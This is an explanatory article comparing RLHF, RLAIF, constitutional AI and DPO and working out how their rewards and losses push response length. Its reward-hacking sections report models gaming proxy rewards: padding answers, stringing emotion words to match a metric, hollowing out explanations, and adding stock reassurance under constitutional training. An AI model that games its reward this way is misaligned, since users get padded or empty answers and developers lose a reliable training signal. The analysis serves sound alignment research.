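# RLHF, RLAIF, constitutional AI and DPO: how they differ and how their rewards shape response length

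## Preference training and why response length matters

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. The original procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human judges. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces them with an AI judge, constitutional AI gives such a judge a set of written principles, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the judgements without a separate scoring model. All four can change the length of a model's answers, often making them longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the growing length and heavier formatting of answers after such training "chattiness". One explanation is that judges tend to prefer longer answers and training teaches the model to produce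 them. Whether that is right depends on what happens at each step between the judge and the finished model.

### From raw text to an assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting it to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that went through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

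A model learns when to stop. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a token limit, so response length, measured in tokens, depends on how likely the end token is at each step. Any training that changes that probability changes response length, whatever its purpose.

The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, token by token. In a small-scale example from Lambert's companion code, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and then stops. The model therefore learns a typical answer length from the example answers before preference training begins.

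Good examples are hard to write, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence advising the user to check a recent source, and its answer was chosen. That answer is correct, but it is also some thirty words long, compared with two for the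 rejected one, and the label doesn't record the reason for the choice.

A reward model learns from such pairs to score answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the approach that later work followed. The researchers took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the result to output one number for a prompt and an answer. They found that comparisons from the same labelling task were so similar that a single pass over the shuffled data made the reward model overfit, an early sign that these models readily learn the particulars of their data.

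In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses actions, in this case tokens. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty discourages drift from the SFT model. In InstructGPT, the reward model gave a single score at the end of the answer. That score doesn't show which tokens raised it, so padding in a good answer can become more likely along with the substance.

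### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half that A is preferred, and a larger gap in A's favour moves it towards one. Because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore stress that pairwise data can identify only relative rewards.

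Suppose that judges compare many pairs in which both answers are equally good and one is longer, and that they pick the longer one 55% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the gap d = r(longer) − r(shorter) that makes the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the average loss

−[0.55 ln P + 0.45 ln(1 − P)], with P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The minimum is at P = 0.55, so the gap is d = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. It should be zero, because the answers are equally good.

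Including the 0.2 lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688. The tilt is still easy to detect, because with about 400 such pairs a rate of 55% is two standard errors from an even split, and preference datasets are usually far larger.

The fitted number also doesn't show how the preference is distributed among judges. If a tenth of the judges always chose the longer answer and the rest chose at random, the rate would still be 55% and the gap 0.2. The policy would then write longer answers for everyone, although only a tenth of the judges preferred them. In real pairs, the longer answer is often also the better one, as in the PRISM example, and a reward model has to separate length from quality using only the text and labels. The 0.2 also describes only the collected pairs. A policy can write answers longer than any of them, and the data do not determine how to score those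 answers.

### Reward hacking, and why length is an easy target

A reward model is a proxy for what the developer wants, and a policy may raise its score without improving the quality of its answers. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the true value of answer y to prompt x and r̃ is the proxy reward. Under the paper's definition, hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability towards answers that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. A looser definition, which suits length better, also includes cases where the score rises but quality stays the same. Both definitions reflect Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

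This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward doesn't quite measure the right thing. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test could miss a bias toward length, because both halves contain the same judges' preferences, and a shared preference for long answers would raise both scores.

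Wang and colleagues describe the exploitation of style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. A model can lengthen a response without knowing the subject by restating a point, adding a caveat or delaying the end token. Longer answers are also often more complete, and raters who struggle to evaluate a complex answer may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that when training compresses many qualities into one score, a simple feature such as length is preserved, while conciseness, which is harder to represent, gets too little weight.

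Rewards can encourage longer responses even without human judges. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) rewarded a model for naming emotions in words that matched a reference list. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each one raised the chance of a match. As a result, the model produced long strings of emotion words.

Reward hacking can also make responses shorter. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model with a reward only for the correct final label. Because explanations earned no reward, they shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, many of them empty of content, followed by just "True" or "False".

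### Useful length, verbosity and hidden reasoning

Some answers need to be long. Instructions for filing a tax return take more tokens than the due date, and would be useless if cut to the same length. Verbosity is length that adds nothing useful, and a token count cannot detect it because someone has to judge the content against the request.

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) sorts verbose responses into five categories: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of several candidate answers meant to include the right one, needless detail and needless formatting. One of its vague answers is "It is very large", where the expected answer was 3029, so even four words can count as verbose. The share of verbose responses was 74.19% for Mistral 7B and 13.62% for Llama 3 70B, the best model in the comparison. Both models are now outdated, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Tackling Length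 Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO, a standard algorithm, doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The researchers attributed the growth to unnecessary length that earned reward.

Many cases are less clear. Lambert prints answers from two versions of Tülu 3 70B to the question of what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The other version had also gone through preference training, using a form of DPO with a control for length. By Lambert's account it gave similar information, but its answer was longer and included numbered points and lists of applications and challenges. A student revising for an examination might welcome the lists, but someone who wanted a definition has to search for it.

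Response length does not include the hidden reasoning tokens that many current models use to work through a problem before writing the answer. OpenAI says in its developer guide that a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. A model can reason at length and reply in one line, and a training method that shortens the reply may leave the reasoning unchanged.

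### What length costs, and what brevity costs

Verbose answers take longer to read and make the point harder to find. They also require more computation and take longer to generate. *AffectGPT-RL* reports that its strings of emotion words slow inference and reduce readability. In a conversation, the model usually receives its earlier answers as input at each later turn, so any padding in them takes up input space each time.

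Hidden reasoning can cost far more than the visible answer. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate. A post on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a 300-token answer that follows 3,000 reasoning tokens, so about 3,300 tokens are billed. Halving the visible answer would cut that charge by less than 5%, so an answer that is much quicker to read may be only slightly cheaper for the operator.

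Brevity has drawbacks too. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to reduce verbosity to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then found a 3% drop in quality for two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It attributes the drop to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% doesn't measure the effect of brevity alone. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes the instruction "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

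### The causal chain

The common explanation of verbose assistants is a chain:

labels → reward model → optimisation → output length

Judges pick the longer of two equally good answers slightly too often, so the reward model fitted to their labels gives a bonus for length. Optimising the policy against that reward model then makes its answers longer by adding tokens that contribute nothing. Each of these steps is a separate claim that may not hold.

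A reward model may not favour length at all. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, including verbose versions rewritten to at least two or three times the original length. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% of the time when it was concise, which is about chance. The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B did better on concise solutions, picking the correct one 84.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for verbose ones. Rewards from a model like Skywork-Qwen-8B would do little to push a policy towards padding, at least in arithmetic.

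Developers can also prevent length growth at the optimisation step. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports both the run that doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses and a second run that rescaled the rewards. In the second run, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length went from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Evidently, most of the gain this model could get from preference training did not require longer answers.

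Answers can also grow longer for reasons other than the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes answers that were correct and earned rising reward but kept getting longer for no gain. It attributes the growth to how the training code averaged the loss over tokens, which favoured verbose correct answers over concise ones. The fix was to change the averaging, with no change to the reward. Length also depends on the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, before any reward is applied, and a system prompt can change it after training, as in Claude Code. Growth in answer length during preference training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model caused it. Better evidence comes from runs that change the reward while keeping the starting model, data and loss fixed.

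## How the four pipelines work and where they differ

To isolate the effect of the reward, a training run has to change one part of the procedure and hold the rest fixed. The names RLHF, RLAIF, constitutional AI and DPO don't reliably show which part changed, because they refer to different aspects of training. RLHF uses preference pairs labeled by people, while RLAIF uses pairs labeled by an AI judge. Constitutional AI is a recipe for a whole training run that includes RLAIF as one stage. DPO is a method for training the model on labeled pairs, and it accepts labels from either source.

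The categories therefore overlap. A developer could write a constitution, have an AI judge apply it to pairs of responses and train on the results with DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used human choices between summaries and between chat answers, but for film reviews it took the labels from an automatic sentiment classifier. So two systems compared as "RLHF" and "DPO" may differ in the labeller, the training algorithm or both.

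Some of the confusion dates back to Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI. According to Lambert, the term RLAIF first appeared there, and researchers were at first unsure how the two ideas in the paper's title were related.

### RLHF and its objective

In RLHF, the SFT model first writes two or more answers to each prompt. People choose between them, and developers fit a reward model to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The reinforcement learning prompts need no human labels because the reward model scores the policy's answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF therefore already relies on supervision by an AI. During training, the reward comes from a model, and people influence it only through the labels they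 gave earlier.

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when every answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely write. With β at 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times more likely than under the reference model is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

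The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

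The best policy is therefore a reweighted version of the reference model. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so a small β magnifies the effect of differences in reward. Suppose judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and the reference model writes the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the long answer 55% of the time, matching the judges. That rises to 88% with β at 0.1 and 98% with β at 0.05. A slight preference in the labels can become an almost fixed habit even when the reward model reproduces the labels perfectly, although real training runs usually stop before they reach the optimum.

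Values of β from different papers are hard to compare. Halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Papers also define β differently. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the penalty by β, so its β of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

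Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly, and developers approach the optimum by trial and error. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy writes a batch of answers, and each is scored by its reward minus β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward from each partial answer. Training makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than predicted and less likely if they led to a worse one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides by the spread of the scores, then applies the result to every token of that answer. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, the first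 becomes less likely, the third becomes more likely, and the second's probability stays about the same. Lee and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a simpler and older method, with a value model as the baseline.

### RLAIF: an AI judge in place of raters

RLAIF changes the source of the labels and can leave every later step unchanged. Lee and colleagues, at Google, used PaLM 2 models to judge pairs of summaries and pairs of chat answers. Human raters liked summaries from the RLAIF-trained model about as much as those from the RLHF-trained one. The main attraction of RLAIF is its lower cost. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. Lambert puts the 2026 figures at under one cent for an AI label and at least a dollar, sometimes over ten, for a human one.

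The judge's prompt has up to four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the next token should be 1 or 2. The researchers used the probabilities of these two tokens, rescaled to add up to one, instead of having the judge write a verdict. For summaries, the judge first explained in writing which candidate was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

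The judge's instructions can affect response length. Lee and colleagues tried a brief instruction, simply to choose the better summary, and a detailed one that resembles guidelines for human raters. The detailed version defines a good summary as a shorter text with the essence of the original, then sets out four criteria: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary has poor coverage if it omits several important pieces of information. None of the criteria covers whether the summary could be shorter, so the judge has explicit grounds to penalise omissions but only the opening definition as a reason to penalise padding.

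The order of the answers also affects the verdict. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, and therefore a different answer. The largest PaLM 2 model did this in 18% of pairs and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always picked the first answer and the smallest nearly always the second. For the training labels, the researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6.

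Averaging over both answer orders removes position bias, because each answer appears once in each position, but it doesn't remove length bias, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

The averaged probability is a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. The reward model learns from it with the same loss as in the earlier 55% example, but 0.6 is the judge's confidence about one pair rather than a share of choices across many pairs. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

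Soft labels matter more with an AI judge than with a crowd of human raters. Suppose the judge gives the longer of two equally good answers a probability of 0.55 every time. With soft labels, the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.2 higher. If the developers round each label to 0 or 1, the longer answer wins every such pair, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap in scores grows. Human raters who leaned the same way would still disagree with one another, which would keep the gap small. Rounding does the most damage when a bias comes with little noise, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data has low noise and high bias, while human preference data has high noise and low bias.

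A further difficulty arises once reinforcement learning begins. The reward model learned from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, and as training changes the policy, its new answers resemble those examples less and less. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Developers can retrain the reward model on recent answers, which takes time, or they can use what the paper calls direct RLAIF and have no reward model at all. In direct RLAIF, the AI judge reads each answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers again work from the probabilities, with the score

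s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

which they then rescale to run from −1 to 1. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5, or 0.44 if the rescaling is linear.

Direct RLAIF avoids the order problem because the judge scores one answer at a time, but this also means there is no concise answer beside a padded one to make the padding obvious. The prompt for chat answers defines a score of 10 as a perfectly helpful and honest response, without mentioning length. The judge does not go stale as a reward model does, but a policy can still learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

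### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without human labels about harm. In Anthropic's earlier work, human labellers had favoured evasive refusals. The new method has a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement learning stage.

The supervised stage begins with a model that RLHF has already made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give it a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and at first it complies. They then ask it to criticise its answer under one of the constitution's 16 principles and rewrite it accordingly. They do this four times, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a model generated the other 140,335. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model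 on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 human-written prompts to keep the new model helpful.

Revision can change length before any reward is involved. The paper includes one full sequence, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first answer gives advice in about 94 words. The first revision replaces the advice with a warning and a suggestion to try food banks, in 37 words. Later revisions hardly change the substance, but the third is 47 words long, partly because it ends with a plea not to commit a crime, and the fourth is 44. One example cannot establish a trend, but it illustrates how repeatedly asking a model to look for faults can add unnecessary sentences to its answer.

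The reinforcement learning stage is RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and these become options A and B in a multiple-choice question for a separate judge, usually a pretrained model. The question includes a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. Under one principle, the judge should choose the less harmful answer, which a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Others cover toxicity, illegal activity or suitability for children. Under three of the 16, the judge should avoid answers that sound preachy, accusatory, condescending or similar. None mentions length. The probabilities the judge assigns to A and B become soft labels, as in the later work by Lee and colleagues. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1.

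They also tried a judge that reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results than a range of 20% to 80% or no limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, a label of 80% to 1.4, and a label of 60% to 0.4. The limit therefore prevents any single judgement, including a mistaken one, from pushing the reward model toward a large gap.

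The original constitutional AI system trained its reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied over 40% of the labels. If a model trained this way writes long answers to everyday questions, the cause may be the human helpfulness labels and have little to do with the constitution.

The constitution did not prevent reward hacking. Some overtrained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. No principle required this reassurance, but it evidently earned reward, and it lengthened the answers. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and informally judged that the answers improved.

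The details of the 2022 experiment are out of date, but Lambert, writing in September 2026, reports that Anthropic still trains its Claude models with constitutional AI. The company has updated the constitution and experimented with principles that groups of outside people wrote. OpenAI has used a related method, deliberative alignment, to train reasoning models to refer to its written policies.

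### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF fits a reward model and then searches for the policy that the reward model implies. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse: given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

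The second term looks like an obstacle, because Z(x) is still a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Write y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. Both respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

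Only probabilities that a language model can compute remain. The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the policy π in training and adjusts π until the observed choices are as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss to minimise is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It is the ordinary reward model loss, with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in the place of the reward. This quantity is the implicit reward. DPO still has a reward, in other words, but stores it in the policy itself, as the difference from the reference model.

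In the 55% example, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. To fit the labels, the implicit reward of the longer answer must exceed that of the shorter one by 0.2. With β at 0.1, this happens when the odds of the long answer over the short one have risen by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the policy now produces the long one 88% of the time, the same as at the RLHF optimum with the same β.

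Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the implicit rewards. Pairs they rank in the wrong order count for more, and pairs they already rank correctly by a wide margin count for little. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting essential, since training without it could make the model degenerate. DPO training needs no separate reward model, value model or text generation, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run than PPO.

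DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices and the reference model gives every answer some probability. In practice, the two methods would agree only if the labelled pairs also determined the reward of every answer that matters. No real dataset does this, so an RLHF reward model and a DPO policy may generalise differently to answers outside the data.

### What DPO loses without fresh answers

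In RLHF, the policy keeps generating new answers and the reward model scores them. If the policy develops a bad habit that appears in no labelled pair, answers with that habit may receive less reward. Basic DPO only computes the probabilities of existing answers, so a new habit doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't correct it.

The DPO loss adds to the problem because it depends on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability taken from both goes to other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are better or worse, or longer or shorter.

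The mismatch is larger when the answers came from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues write that the reference model should ideally be the one that produced the pairs, but developers often prefer to reuse public datasets. For a chat dataset whose original model was unavailable, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference. This brings the reference model closer to the data and also teaches it the length of the chosen answers before DPO begins. Unlike PPO, DPO cannot use prompts without labels. In the summary experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO, even though only PPO had these extra prompts.

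A policy that trains on freshly sampled answers can learn to produce more of those that the reward model scores too highly, and this risk grows as the reward model becomes out of date. RLHF with a fixed reward model faces this risk because it scores new answers using old judgements. Basic DPO uses old answers and old judgements, so it cannot exploit a reward model's flaws in this way, but it also has no check on how it generalises.

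Iterative DPO restores sampling by training in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a judge or reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs, often with the latest policy as the new reference model. The data stay fixed within a round, but the next round's labels are based on what the policy has since learned to write. If answers have become padded, a judge that penalizes padding can correct this in the next round. A judge that rates long answers higher can make them longer with each round, especially when the reference model is also updated, because the penalty for drift then restarts from zero.

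### The methods compared

The table lists direct RLAIF and iterative DPO separately because each changes the point at which new answers or new judgements arrive. The entries for constitutional AI describe the 2022 system.

| Method | Who judges | What the judge is told | Where the reward is stored | Fresh answers in training | Where length can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Guidelines, often as broad as "more helpful" | Separate reward model | Yes, throughout | Raters' preferences; the reward model's scores for answers unlike the labelled ones |
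| RLAIF | AI judge | A prompt, with or without detailed criteria | Separate reward model | Yes, throughout | The judge's preferences; the wording of the criteria; the reward model |
| Direct RLAIF | AI judge, during training | Rate one answer from 1 to 10 | No stored copy; the judge scores each answer | Yes, throughout | The judge's view of a single answer with nothing beside it |
| Constitutional AI | AI judge for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | AI judge: one of 16 principles, none about length | One reward model for both kinds of label | Yes, throughout | Revised answers in the supervised stage; both kinds of label; the reward model |
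| DPO | People or an AI judge, beforehand | Depends on the source of the labels | In the policy, relative to the reference model | No | Length differences within pairs; the loss itself; answers outside the data |
| Iterative DPO | Usually an AI judge or a reward model, between rounds | Depends on the judge | In the policy, relative to a reference model that may move | Yes, between rounds | As for DPO, with the judge's preferences applied again in each round |

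### How recent pipelines combine the methods

Developers now rarely use one of these methods alone. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, had supervised training on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs that included the model's own answers, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check that needs no judge, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert attributes a substantial rise in chattiness to the preference stage. The order of the stages matters when measuring the finished model, because the last stage can change the response length that an earlier one established.

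DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, shifted most of the training effort to verifiable rewards. After a first round of supervised training on reasoning examples, its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They then sampled answers from the resulting model, filtered them, and used them in a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which were general queries. They used reward models for general preferences only in a final round, alongside more reasoning problems. A bias in those reward models would therefore affect a model whose habits, including its hidden reasoning, had mostly formed in earlier training.

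AI judges can also score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. The score can then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning where no simple check exists. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Most of its ten items concern what the answer should contain or how well it reads, and one rewards precision without unnecessary or irrelevant detail. Another example, a prompt for generating science rubrics, specifies 7 to 20 items and suggests one about conciseness only where brevity is valued, in the lowest category of importance. If most items reward the presence of something, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. But a rubric can also penalise padding more directly than a general request for the better answer, if it includes an item against padding and gives that item enough weight.

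In 2026 several developers added a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They train specialist models for different domains, each with its own supervised data and rewards, and then combine their skills in one final model. The final model writes an answer, a specialist assigns a probability to every token in it, and training moves the final model towards the specialist. The technical report for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to describe the current form of the process. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

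In distillation, a specialist model that learned to give long answers from a biased reward can pass that tendency on to the final model, even though the final stage uses no preference labels or reward model. A specialist that tends to give short answers can also reverse an increase in length from an earlier stage. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full procedures, and Lambert describes ChatGPT and Claude in 2026 as the products of many rounds of training. For those systems, knowing that a company uses RLHF or constitutional AI is not enough to tell which stage determined the length of an answer.

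## What the training objectives imply about length

The formulas behind these methods allow some predictions about response length before training. Some formulas amplify a preference for length already in the labels. Others depend directly on the number of tokens in an answer, so they could change response length even if the labels had no length bias.

### How a small length bonus grows

In the earlier example, judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.2. Suppose the answers have 100 and 200 tokens and the reference model writes them equally often. At the optimum, the odds of the long answer over the short one are exp(0.2/β).

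| β | Odds of long to short | Share of long answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 188 |
| 0.04 | 148 | 99% | 199 |

At β = 0.04, the same reward gap has made the average answer a third longer.

The table assumes that only two answers exist and that training reaches the optimum. With two answers, length cannot rise above 200 tokens, but real models choose among many lengths. Suppose instead that the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve around 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and that each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward, again 0.2 per 100 tokens. The optimal policy's lengths then follow a bell curve of the same width, centred 0.002 × 50² / β tokens higher. That shift is 10 tokens at β = 0.5, 50 at β = 0.1 and 125 at β = 0.04, and it grows without limit as β falls. If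 the standard deviation were 25 tokens, each shift would be a quarter as large, because the reference model would produce fewer long answers. This calculation assumes, doubtfully, that the reward keeps rising at the same rate for answers longer than any that judges labelled.

The optimal share also depends on how often the reference model writes each answer. If it writes the 200-token answer only once in a hundred samples, that answer's optimal share is 7% at β = 0.1 and 60% at β = 0.04. In practice, a policy can only reinforce long answers that it samples, so a rare long answer may stay rare.

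Training amplifies any difference in reward, including differences due to quality. Suppose the short answer is better and gets a reward of 0.3 for it, while the long one still gets its bonus of 0.2. The short answer's reward is then 0.1 higher, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes it 73% of the time, compared with 95% without the length bonus. The bonus therefore raises the average length from 105 to 127 tokens, even though the policy still usually writes the better, shorter answer.

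### Sums over tokens in DPO

In DPO, length can also affect the implicit reward. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is a sum, and the implicit reward is β times the sum of the log ratios between the trained and reference models, one for each token. Suppose training has made every token in a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer about 2% more likely than under the reference model, a log ratio of 0.02. With β at 0.1, the shorter answer has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2 and the longer one has 0.4, even though the log ratio per token is the same in both.

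*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this sum makes DPO-trained models verbose, in addition to the effect of any bias in the labels. In their account, DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when that answer is shorter. Pairs with a long chosen answer then contribute more to training, so the model learns to write longer answers.

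The direction of the effect depends on the signs of the log ratios. DPO can make both answers less likely than under the reference model, which makes both log ratios negative. With a log ratio of −0.02 per token, the rewards in the example are −0.2 and −0.4, so the shorter answer has the higher reward. If the log ratio is 0.02 per token for the chosen answer and −0.02 for the rejected one, the rewards differ by 0.6 whichever answer is longer.

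An overestimated reward also probably doesn't lead to a stronger update. Each pair's update has a weight of βσ(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the implicit rewards, so the weight shrinks as the gap grows. A gap of 0.2 gives σ(−Δ) = 0.45, and a gap of −0.2 gives 0.55, so an overestimated reward makes the update weaker. At the first step, every gap is zero and every pair has the same weight.

Length affects how many tokens each update reaches. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the update pushes the probability of 200 tokens up and 100 down. If most chosen answers in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, the updates push more tokens up than down. That could plausibly teach a model to keep writing, but the formula doesn't determine how these changes affect the end token in new answers.

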